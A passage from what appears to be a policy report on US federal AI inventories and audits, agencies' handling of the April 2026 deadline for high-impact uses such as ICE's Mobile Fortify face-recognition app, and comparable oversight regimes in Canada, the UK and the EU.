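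The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, published a wider audit in January 2025. It examined whether DHS had developed and implemented policies for governing AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use*. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported that DHS had issued guidance and appointed a Chief AI Officer, but had not properly validated the data in its inventory. The department also relied on vendors' assessments of their own products and did little checking itself, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

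DHS had adopted new checks on its inventory in October 2024. The inspector general's criticism may therefore describe the process before that change.

The public inventories omit intelligence work, but Congress has required inspectors general to audit how intelligence agencies adopt AI. One such audit is the Energy Department Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024). The law behind the audit calls for policies and standards but also aims to bring AI into intelligence operations, so an agency can fall short by adopting too little AI or by controlling it badly.

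### Counting generative AI

In July 2025, GAO used the inventories to measure the spread of generative AI. Across 11 agencies, generative uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses rose from 571 to 1,110. More than half of the 282 generative uses were still being planned, acquired or developed.

GAO identified the generative AI uses by reading their names and summaries, then asked each agency to confirm the result. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer in time, so its figure is GAO's estimate.

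The auditors again found duplicate entries and empty fields. They considered the data good enough for a general overview, which is reasonable, since a few duplicates could not account for a ninefold increase. But the data could be too poor to show whether a particular tool has an appeal process. GAO did not assess the safeguards on individual uses, but Defense Department and NASA officials told it that some users feel falsely certain about what these systems produce. That is a reason to test human oversight instead of assuming it works.

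### The Small Business Administration

GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, contains the clearest case of an agency failing to record a tool. In 2021, the Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. The tool estimated the risk of fraud in applications for loan forgiveness and automatically cleared those it rated low-risk. Such a tool would probably be presumed high-impact under M-25-21, because the memorandum's list includes both fraud detection and eligibility for benefits.

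SBA did not report the tool, so GAO's 2023 review recorded SBA as having no AI and counted it among the ten agencies that had met every requirement that applied to them.

SBA published no inventory at all until March 2026, and its officials gave GAO different explanations for different years.

| Date | What SBA did | Officials' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2023 | Published nothing, although it had the fraud tool | They had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office |
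| 2024 | Listed 21 uses internally and promised to publish an inventory by December, but did not | They did not know why; the responsible staff had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions |
| March 2025 | Paused all its AI | New leaders wanted to check it against recent executive orders and their own priorities |
| June to December 2025 | Began seven pilots or preparations for pilots | They wanted to test security, value and performance |
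| March 12, 2026 | Published its first inventory, listing those seven | – |

Officials could not tell GAO whether SBA had sent its 2024 inventory to OMB. OMB should have been able to check, but the public still had no inventory more than a year later.

By March 2025, SBA had paused, shut down or never deployed each of the 21 uses on the internal list. GAO does not report how many had been running or what safeguards they had. The pause stopped more AI than any deadline is known to have stopped at a single agency, but it is poor evidence that the duty to stop works, because it began before OMB issued M-25-21 and SBA applied it to every use, risky or not.

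SBA's March 2026 inventory came six weeks after OMB's deadline. All seven entries had operational dates in 2025, although officials told GAO that the projects were in early development and had no end users. Because OMB's form has no separate date for pilots, a reader could easily have assumed that SBA was already relying on these tools.

Like SBA, other agencies lost track of what their employees used. In 2021, GAO examined 20 agencies that employed law enforcement officers and owned or used facial recognition systems. Most did not keep track of the outside systems their employees used, such as those belonging to states or companies. GAO asked 13 agencies to start tracking them, and ten had done so by November 2023.

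### Whether later guidance fixed the causes

Agencies often blamed unclear instructions, some of which OMB and the CIO Council have since clarified. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had invented stages of development because none of the template's options fit and it had no "other" option. The 2024 guidance defined five stages, which OMB reduced to four in 2025. In the 2022 inventories, 28% of uses had no stage. In the 2025 list, about 9% lacked one of the four standard stages. The two lists cover different agencies, but the improvement is so large that the clearer options probably helped.

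The rule on research has been harder to settle. State Department officials had listed research projects because they expected the projects to go into use, while USAID had included some by mistake. The 2024 guidance clarified what counted as research, and officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that their totals fell as a result. OMB then widened the rule again in 2025. NASA reported 390 uses for fiscal 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. These changes made the lists much less useful for tracking an agency over time, though each version of the rule may have been clear.

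OMB has not settled what counts as AI, but it now tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure. This will produce more entries that don't belong, like CISA's scoring tool. Wrongly including a use is still better than leaving one out, because readers can only challenge entries they can see.

At SBA, nobody was clearly responsible for the inventory, a problem that new definitions would not have fixed. M-25-21 assigns the inventory to the Chief AI Officer, and SBA had a new Chief AI Officer by 2025. Even so, officials told GAO in February 2026 that they were still working out who should collect and report the entries. By contrast, DHS's October 2024 guidance gives each bureau an inventory manager, who must consult people with technical and operational knowledge of each use. A department-wide lead then reviews the submissions.

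SBA had also lost the staff who did the work in 2024. OMB can specify what an agency must report, but the agency has to write down who gathers, reviews and publishes the information. Federal standards for internal control called for such records before OMB wrote any rules on AI, so this was a failure of ordinary administration.

### Which recommendations agencies carried out

After the 2023 review, agencies completed four recommendations, none of them about inventories. According to GAO, OPM completed two on using staff rotations to spread AI expertise, and the Transportation Department completed one on its plans for regulating AI. The fourth was for OMB to publish a roadmap of its AI policies. GAO closed it in July 2024 because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 served that purpose, but President Trump rescinded the order six months later.

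GAO's status notes, which run to August 2024, list all 15 recommendations on correcting inventories as open. They also list as open all ten recommendations on plans to fix or retire AI that did not meet the principles in Executive Order 13960. In July 2025, GAO confirmed that nine of the 15 inventory recommendations were still open. The other six were made to agencies outside that review.

A recommendation can remain open even after an agency has taken some action. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had updated its inventory but did not supply a copy. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs supplied their 2023 inventories, but GAO found that both still had gaps.

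DHS completed all eight recommendations from the February 2024 audit within a year. They were easier to complete because seven concerned a single tool and each asked for something specific, such as a metric or a monitoring plan. The eighth asked DHS to check the accuracy of its inventory. GAO closed it because of DHS's new guidance on producing the inventory, although GAO's separate recommendation that DHS fill the gaps in the inventory was still open in July 2025.

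DHS accepted all 20 of its inspector general's recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov. SBA agreed to write procedures for its inventory, as GAO recommended, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

SBA may have little time to act while the law still requires an inventory. GAO describes the requirement as running through 2027, which fits the earlier of the requirement's two possible expiry dates. Nine agencies still had open recommendations in July 2025, after 19 months to complete them. If SBA also takes 19 months, it will finish in December 2027, the month in which the requirement may end.

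### Why the safeguards remain largely untested

The six reviews covered the existence and completeness of the lists much better than they covered the AI.

| Review | List exists | Fields complete | Entries true | Safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early orders, December 2022 | Checked | – | – | – |
| Twenty inventories, December 2023 | Checked | Checked | Partly, through officials | Checked for plans only |
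| Homeland Security, February 2024 | Checked | – | Two entries | One tool, on paper |
| Homeland Security, January 2025 | – | – | Checked whether DHS validated its data | Checked policies |
| Generative AI, July 2025 | Checked | Checked | Which uses were generative | – |
| Small Business Administration, May 2026 | Checked | – | Found an unlisted use | – |

GAO's framework gives auditors some of the tools for a deeper check, including questions and audit procedures on data, performance and monitoring, but it sets no pass mark. An auditor who tested the hiring software on old applications could report how many good applicants it missed and criticize the agency for not knowing that number, but would have no formal standard for deciding that it was too high.

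Audits can also take longer than the rules stay in force. The four GAO reviews took between 13 and 20 months, while M-24-10 lasted just over 12. If GAO had begun a similar audit of the memorandum's minimum practices on the day OMB issued them, OMB would probably have replaced them before GAO could publish. Agencies' use of AI also changes during an audit. DHS's inventory grew from 21 uses to 50 while GAO was examining the first version.

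An agency's own review can be quicker and go deeper, as DHS's did when it checked the Hurricane Score for bias in 2024. DHS officials had the data and could act on the results, but they were judging their own department's tool. An inspector general could run the same kind of test on the hiring software, with access to the agency's records and no stake in whether it stays in use.

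## What happened to risky uses at the April 2026 deadline

From April 3, 2026, M-25-21 required agencies to stop any high-impact use of AI that did not meet the minimum practices, unless it had a waiver or qualified as a pilot. Most of the evidence comes from the agencies themselves, in the inventories they updated around the deadline and in their answers to FedScoop, which contacted 28 of them that month.

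FedScoop reported where 15 agencies stood. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had not identified any high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an update nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security published its update in July.

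| Outcome | Other agencies, April 2026 | Homeland Security, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard fields filled in | 90 uses at Veterans Affairs, one at Labor | Most high-impact uses |
| Retired or paused | One at State, an unknown number at Labor, some of four at Veterans Affairs | The Hurricane Score, a résumé screener, a Coast Guard detection tool |
| Relabeled as not high-impact | Two at Energy, one at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | At least two, for traveler identity and visa records |
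| Returned to pilot or pre-deployment | The rest of the four at Veterans Affairs | A license-plate tool |
| Kept with safeguards missing or unfinished | Two at State, one at NASA, one at EPA | Possibly the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify |

### Veterans Affairs, Labor and five other agencies

Veterans Affairs reported on far more uses than any of the others. It answered the nine risk questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four more out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to the pre-deployment stage. If it added none in the meantime, it withdrew about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses. Staff should not use a tool at the pre-deployment stage, but the inventory does not confirm that they have stopped.

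Labor made the broadest claim. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet federal standards. Labor did not name or count these uses, so the statement would be true even if there were none. Outsiders cannot tell by comparing the department's earlier and new inventories, because the earlier one did not give risk levels. The only high-impact use in the new inventory is software that removes personally identifiable information.

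State and NASA spokespeople made statements to FedScoop that did not match their agencies' inventories. State said it had decommissioned nothing, but its new inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired. Its other two high-impact uses met some of the practices, but neither entry described an appeal process. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but according to its inventory, the agency was still developing the monitoring protocols and had not completed an independent review. If the tool was in full use and had no waiver, M-25-21 required NASA to stop using it until both were done.

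EPA and Energy reduced their compliance work by reclassifying AI uses. EPA decided that an AI records management system was not high-impact after all. It kept another deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements. After the deadline for corrective actions had passed, EPA told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its uses and would take "any necessary corrective actions".

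Energy removed the high-impact label from its only two deployed uses that had it, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change may be right, since most people use an office assistant to draft and summarize, and M-25-21 might not cover Oak Ridge at all because a contractor operates it. But a manager could ask Copilot to compare job candidates. Energy did not respond to FedScoop, and because office assistants are not among the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact, M-25-21 did not require it to explain the change in writing.

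The General Services Administration told FedScoop that it had not needed to terminate any uses for noncompliance. Its inventory does not sort uses by risk, so the public cannot tell whether the deadline applied to any of them.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that these agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, and called it "pretty concerning" that some were still struggling to report progress.

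### Homeland Security's July update

DHS had a better excuse than most agencies for being late, because a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its survey. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept the shutdown as a reason for missing a legal obligation, since everyone had known the deadline in advance. The shutdown could explain a late inventory but would not justify running a high-impact tool without safeguards.

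In July, DHS generally filled in the risk fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses, which were at various stages, FedScoop reported. DHS also changed several labels, and some of the changes removed information that had been public since January.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) classified its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool as presumed high-impact but not meeting the definition. It gave no justification and erased the answers it had already published about the tool's safeguards. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said this might be the most troubling entry, because CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". The new classification let CBP leave the fields blank, but the safeguards presumably still exist, and keeping the old answers would have taken no extra work.

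DHS did explain why it downgraded the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use when they screen visa applications. It described the tool as an advanced search function whose output is not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation is less convincing because the tool also uses face recognition to detect fraud, and linking an applicant's face to someone else's file could lead to a refusal.

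Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason and deleted every safeguard field. The deleted answers had all read "in-progress", so they gave the public little information about actual safeguards, but they were evidence that ICE had not finished them.

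The new status would be a real restriction if ICE had cut the number of officers or places using the tool and set an end date. If ICE changed only the label, drivers are no better protected, and the agency no longer has to complete the practices. Readers cannot tell which happened because the inventory has no question about how many people use a tool or how many plates it reads. Under M-25-21, pilots should also let people opt out when possible, but this is hard to arrange for drivers who may not know the tool has read their plates.

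One change went the other way. In January, ICE listed Real-Time Language Translation Services, a high-impact tool for immigration interviews, as pre-deployment. The July entry lists it as deployed since June 2025. If that date is right, ICE had already used the tool for about seven months when it published the January inventory, and it did not have to answer the risk questions because it had listed the wrong stage. Bowman criticized the delay but praised the new entry, which names the vendor and describes the risks and what ICE does about them.

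DHS also deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant that sorted travelers' questions for human agents and had been in use since December 2024. OMB's rules call for marking a discontinued use as retired. Because DHS deleted the entry instead, a reader cannot tell whether DHS shut AskTSA down or just stopped listing it.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people in the field. According to DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, ICE's January 2026 inventory entry, the app went into operation on May 20, 2025. An officer photographs a person's face or identity document, or takes contactless fingerprints. The app sends the data to CBP, whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches, with biographic information, to the officer's phone.

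These are only possible matches because Mobile Fortify has to find an unknown face among a huge number of images, whereas software that verifies a traveler's identity can compare the traveler's face with a single passport photo. Vanderbilt Law School puts the number of images at 200 million, while Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. The larger figure may include images that an ordinary search does not use.

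Searching more images creates more chances for error. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in every 100 million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would produce two wrong matches on average. If the person is not in the database, every match is wrong. DHS launched the app to "determine or verify" identities, but it cannot verify them, according to WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*.

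ICE deployed the app while it was still an unfinished beta version, according to a fact sheet by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats. ICE labeled the app high-impact, so there was no dispute that the minimum practices applied. But eight months after launch, its answers to all nine risk questions were some version of "in-progress". It had not finished the pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the fail-safe or the appeal process. It planned to identify the app's potential impacts during the assessment. The answer about operator training repeats the one about monitoring protocols, probably because of a copying error.

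ICE was arguably breaking the rules before the deadline. M-25-21 gave agencies a year to document the practices for AI already in use, but ICE launched Mobile Fortify almost seven weeks after the memorandum. On that reading, ICE should have followed the practices before any officer used the app. FedScoop, however, treated April 3 as the deadline for all high-impact uses, including new ones.

The entry also shows how a gap in testing can arise when one agency owns an AI model and another uses it. ICE wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models and referred readers to CBP, which owns them and whose vendor is NEC. According to Biometric Update, CBP describes the same matching systems mainly as tools for border crossings, airports and trusted traveler programs. A traveler at an airport usually stands still in front of a fixed camera, while an officer on a street may photograph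 someone in poor light who is turning away. Good results at airports would therefore not show how often the app fails on the street, and ICE had not finished its own testing.

ICE and CBP were still using the app in June, more than two months after the deadline, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). They may have completed all nine items in the nine weeks between the January inventory and April 3, or DHS may have granted a waiver. If neither happened, M-25-21 required them to stop. FedScoop's account of the July update does not mention the app.

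#### Errors and arrests

Illinois and Chicago allege that agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to the news site The Biggish. That would be more than 400 scans a day since the launch. Even if only one scan in a thousand identified the wrong person, that would be about 100 mistakes.

Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR that ICE has detained people whom face recognition wrongly identified. The Biggish describes testimony from an agent who did not know which match for a woman was correct. Agents detained her anyway, citing a "possible match", that she spoke Spanish, and that she was with people they suspected of being noncitizens. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that, in a case over warrantless immigration arrests, sworn testimony and court findings indicated that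 a face-recognition tool and the ELITE app contributed to street arrests.

An earlier DHS policy barred officials from using face recognition as the only basis for an enforcement action. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), advocacy groups objected that ICE was breaking with this policy by treating a match as a definitive determination of immigration status. The policy might not have helped the woman in the testimony, because the agents also had other reasons, however weak. A fail-safe could have done more, for example by making the app withhold names when its best matches disagree and requiring officers to ignore the scan.

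DHS removed its department-wide limits on face recognition when it approved the app in May 2025, according to The Biggish. If so, the minimum practices mattered more, because they were among the few remaining rules requiring checks on how well the app worked.

#### Protesters, observers and local police

Other objections to the app would remain even if it made no mistakes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a congressional hearing in June that DHS had used face recognition on protesters and identified people who attended protests in both Oregon and Newark, NPR reported. The minimum practices cover how agencies manage a tool's risks, but they do not prohibit scanning protesters' faces. Since the public cannot enforce M-25-21, people who object to the scans have to sue under other laws.

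Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on January 12. In their complaint, *Illinois v Trump Administration* (State of Illinois, 2026), they challenge what they call a "Biometric Scanning Policy". According to Biometric Update, they argue that agents collect face images and fingerprints without suspicion, and that this exceeds the department's statutory authority and violates privacy protections in the state constitution. DHS planned to ask the court by March 16 to dismiss the case (Mustafa, 2026, *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*).

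In February, Maine residents who had watched and recorded immigration operations sued, saying agents had collected images of their faces and license plates and called them "domestic terrorists". Judge John Woodcock refused an emergency order on March 23. He found that the residents had not shown that the agents were following a policy set by DHS leaders, and he had no evidence of a database of protesters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection*. ICE officials disavowed the alleged conduct and said they were considering discipline. The residents asked for a preliminary injunction on October 2 and filed their last brief supporting it two weeks later, according to *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), a case page by Protect Democracy, which represents them.

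A third suit, EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), followed in California in July. EPIC and three observers allege that DHS secretly adopted a policy of collecting records on people who protest or watch its agents. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, says a Border Patrol agent told her he had "facial recognition". The plaintiffs also allege that DHS used such records to retaliate, including by canceling observers' trusted traveler status, which speeds people through airport security and border checks. They rely mainly on the Privacy Act, which generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. The act makes an exception for records within the scope of authorized law enforcement, and DHS will probably argue that the exception applies.

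DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that ICE respects civil liberties and privacy. According to Vanderbilt Law School, DHS has also described "formal privacy oversight" of Mobile Fortify, with "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. But an internal document that 404 Media obtained says that people cannot decline a scan and that DHS keeps the images for 15 years, regardless of citizenship. Limits on access can protect the data after a scan but do not make the match more accurate.

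DHS denies having a database of protesters. Mullin's statement does not disprove this, since officers could compare new photos with visa records. But to know that someone attended both protests, DHS must have kept some record of the first one.

DHS has also extended this kind of tool to local police. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that more than a thousand agencies could get a similar app, the ICE Task Force Module. According to NPR, the app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, then either tells the officer to "not detain or arrest" the person or provides a code for getting more information from ICE. An internal DHS document gives a launch date of September 2025, four months before ICE reported that its safeguards for Mobile Fortify were unfinished. It is unclear whether the two apps use the same technology. If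 they do, local officers got it before ICE had finished testing it for its own officers.

### Why agencies retired tools

A tool's retirement near the deadline does not prove that the rule caused it. The evidence for that is stronger if the tool lacked a required practice, the agency gave that as its reason, and nothing else explains the timing. None of the known retirements meets all three conditions.

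Labor came closest to giving a reason. It told FedScoop that it had stopped uses because they fell short of federal standards, but it did not say which uses. The timing of the four changes at Veterans Affairs is the strongest evidence that the deadline had an effect. The department withdrew those tools in the same update that completed the fields for the other 90, and the changes removed the need to comply. Some of the four might have ended anyway, but the deadline probably influenced at least when the department acted.

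The deadline is a weaker explanation for why State and the Coast Guard retired their pilots. A pilot that meets OMB's conditions does not have to complete the practices, so neither agency needed to end its trial on April 3. They may have ended the pilots because the tools did not work, which would be a good reason but would not show that the duty to stop had any effect.

ICE's résumé screener is the best candidate for a DHS use that ended because of the deadline. In January, ICE listed it as high-impact, with its testing, impact assessment, independent review and monitoring protocols all unfinished, according to FedScoop. By July, ICE had retired it, as the rule requires, but the agency also faced other pressures. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though that may have been a different tool. ICE's hiring and vetting were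 also under scrutiny as its workforce grew. ICE did not say why or exactly when it stopped using the screener, so the timing fits several explanations.

The end of ICE's Hurricane Score is harder to attribute to the rule. The model predicted which noncitizens under supervision outside detention would abscond. It rated each person from one to five, using factors such as their number of violations, their time in the supervision program and whether they had a travel document, Fortune (2024) reported. ICE valued the model because it let officers quickly assess case information for thousands of people, according to its inventory entry, DHS's *Hurricane Score*.

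By the end of 2024, DHS had shut down at least two other tools that could affect immigration decisions. One checked asylum applications for signs of fraud, and the other predicted approvals of Form I-539, which people use to extend or change a temporary stay. DHS kept the Hurricane Score, according to Tech Policy Press. The score had been through a bias review that year, and M-25-21 requires less than M-24-10 did. It therefore seems unlikely that ICE retired the score because it could no longer meet the required practices.

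A flaw in the model's design is a more plausible reason. According to Lawfare, the model's inputs included how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. If an officer ordered closer monitoring as a precaution, the model might have treated that as a sign of risk and raised the person's score, which would then have seemed to justify the monitoring. The 2024 bias review looked for differences between demographic groups, so it could have missed a problem that affected all of them equally.

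Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. The administration's preference for detention may also have made the score less useful, since it helped with decisions about people outside detention. Impact assessments under M-25-21 must compare a tool's benefits with the existing process, so the rule could still have contributed by making officials notice that the score was not worth keeping. But DHS has not published an assessment that would show this.

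Across these cases, the deadline had a clearer effect on what agencies disclosed than on what they stopped. Veterans Affairs added answers for 90 uses, and DHS filled in most of its fields, though late. Agencies are known to have retired or withdrawn from deployment fewer than ten high-impact tools, not counting whatever Labor stopped. That small number would be good news if nearly all high-impact uses had working safeguards, but the inventories cannot establish whether they did.

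### What a completed field can show

An agency can fill in a field without finishing the work. ICE's January entry for Mobile Fortify had no blank risk fields, although none of the safeguards was complete, so it would have looked fully reported to anyone counting blanks. DHS's July answers are therefore useful only if the reader checks the content of each one, including whether it is still marked "in-progress".

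Even when an office answers that a safeguard is complete, most of the important information is missing because the form has no question about test results. An office whose hiring software misses 30 of the best 100 applicants can truthfully give the same answer about testing as an office whose software misses three.

Safeguards can also exist without helping the people who need them. If ICE reported an appeal process for Mobile Fortify, for example, a reader would need to know how quickly it works. Someone detained because of a wrong match needs a correction within minutes or hours, and an answer six weeks later would do little for her.

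The DHS inspector general found that the department had not sufficiently documented how it tested its systems for effects on privacy and civil rights, according to Lawfare. Without those documents, an outside reviewer cannot tell whether "testing complete" refers to a careful trial or a brief demonstration by the vendor, and even an honest official who reports it may not know.

Relabeling can also make compliance look better than it is. Suppose a department has 100 deployed high-impact uses and has completed the practices for 80. If it decides that ten of the unfinished ones are not high-impact, its completion rate rises from 80% to 89%, even though it has added no safeguards. Returning those ten to pilot status would have the same effect. A fair count would follow the original 100 uses and report what happened to each, including any that no longer appear on the list.

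For Mobile Fortify, DHS could provide better evidence from its own records. It could take a random sample of scans, establish who each person was from documents or fingerprints, and count how often the app had suggested the wrong person. It could also report how many of the misidentified people officers detained and for how long. The sample would have to include people officers released, because a study limited to arrests would miss cases in which an officer noticed the mistake in time.

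## The same gap in Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Agencies were using many of the tools covered by the April 2026 deadline before they had to show that the tools were safe. Canada requires an assessment before a system starts. The United Kingdom asks departments to publish a record of each tool, and the European Union (EU) has written safeguards into law but postponed most of them until December 2027.

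### Canada's scored assessment

Canada has no general AI law. Its most ambitious AI bill died when Parliament dissolved before the 2025 election, and the privacy bill that followed in June 2026 covers only some automated decisions, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). Federal departments instead follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets rules for how departments operate. Like an OMB memorandum, the directive is an internal instruction that the government can change without a parliamentary vote.

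The directive covers more systems than the US rules do because it has no "principal basis" test. It applies to a system that "makes or supports" a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Hiring software that scores applications would therefore be covered even if a recruiter read every application, because the scores still support the recruiter's decision.

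Even fairly modest tools go through the process. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* presents the assessment of a virtual assistant that checks pay advisers' questions against approved policies. A US agency might not have to list such a tool separately in its inventory.

Before a system goes into production, the senior official responsible for the program must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the assessment as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers are scored, and the risk score as a percentage of the maximum places the system at one of four levels, each with its own safeguards.

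| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Not required | May be automated | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automated | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make it | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

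Suppose the hiring software receives 116 of a possible 200 points for risk. That is 58%, which puts it at Level III, so a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. But if the office earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, for instance by consulting experts and documenting how it checks its data, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The score falls to about 99 points, or 49%, which puts the software at Level II. The directive then no longer requires a person to make the final decision or the department head to approve the system.

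This gives offices a reason to take precautions early, when they can still change the system. But the precautions that earn the deduction may have little to do with the safeguard it removes. Good documentation, for example, does not make it safer to reject applicants automatically. The score also depends on the office's own answers and does not include an error rate.

A points system still leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "a principal basis". An outsider who reads a published assessment can challenge an answer and work out whether a different one would have changed the level. Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the AI system's functions or scope change.

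It is harder to tell how many departments comply. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, lists the federal employment and transportation agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have used the process, so it has reached some sensitive areas of government, including policing. But a department that skips an assessment publishes nothing, so the number of published assessments cannot give a compliance rate without a reliable list of the systems that needed one.

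The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written for a consultation, also lists the directive's scope, expert review and the timing of publication among the challenges. If an assessment is published after a system launches, people cannot use it to object beforehand. In November 2024, officials drafted wording that would require the responsible official to approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

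### The United Kingdom's public records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies use to describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. Despite its name, it is not a formal standard for testing AI. The government published it in November 2021, a year after an algorithm that estimated grades for cancelled school exams turned out to favor private school students. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, secrecy made controversies like this one worse, and officials might have prevented some of the harm by sharing information earlier.

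Few public bodies used the template while it was voluntary. In February 2024, the government announced that it would require central departments to use it. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so public bodies had published only six in the first two and a half years. The total had reached 125 by April 2026.

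The requirement probably caused much of this increase, though departments also got more help. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a campaign that began in July 2025 to help public bodies identify their tools and write records.

The government also met its main target, which was to publish records by the end of 2025 for all relevant tools that its departments had identified by March 2025. The target left out arm's-length bodies, which carry out public functions at some distance from ministers. The Government Digital Service wrote that the records give "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms, which is too strong because a department could meet the target without recording a tool it had overlooked or adopted after March. US auditors found the same weakness when the Small Business Administration failed to list its fraud tool.

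The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows departments to withhold information that could endanger safety, prejudice law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or help people "game" a process. The last reason makes sense for some details of the hiring software, such as which phrases raise a score, because applicants could add those phrases. It would not justify withholding the share of good applicants that the software misses, since nobody can use that figure to cheat.

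A record does not require a department to test, fix or stop using a tool, and the people affected will see it only if they look for it. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. The committee called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Its examples of harm include the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Someone harmed in this way may have a claim under equality or data protection law, but the committee warned that gaps between the rules will leave some people without redress.

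Campaigners reached a harsher conclusion that month. The Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be…* (2026) describes public-sector AI as opaque and unaccountable, and calls for regulation based on human rights. Three members of Parliament from different parties wrote forewords for the group's report. The description of public-sector AI as opaque is less accurate than it was in 2024, when there were few records. But it is fair to criticise the ATRS itself as unaccountable, because a department can publish an unflattering record and carry on as before.

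### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to companies as well as public bodies. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Their developers must manage the risks, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Public authorities that use these systems will have to monitor them, in most cases assess their effects on fundamental rights, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

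A provider can claim that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. US agencies give similar reasons for many of their tools. The provider must document its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. But the exemption never applies to profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how well someone would do a job. Software that scores applicants therefore remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads the applications carefully.

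The Act does not define an "appropriate" level of accuracy for hiring software. Lawmakers left technical details like this to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. Without a standard, the provider has to choose its own method and persuade the authorities that the method is good enough.

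#### How late standards delayed the law

The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and from the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for the standards |
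| April 2025 | The two bodies miss their first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss an extended deadline |
| July 27, 2026 | The amendment enters into force, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard is published |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties start for the listed areas, including hiring and policing |
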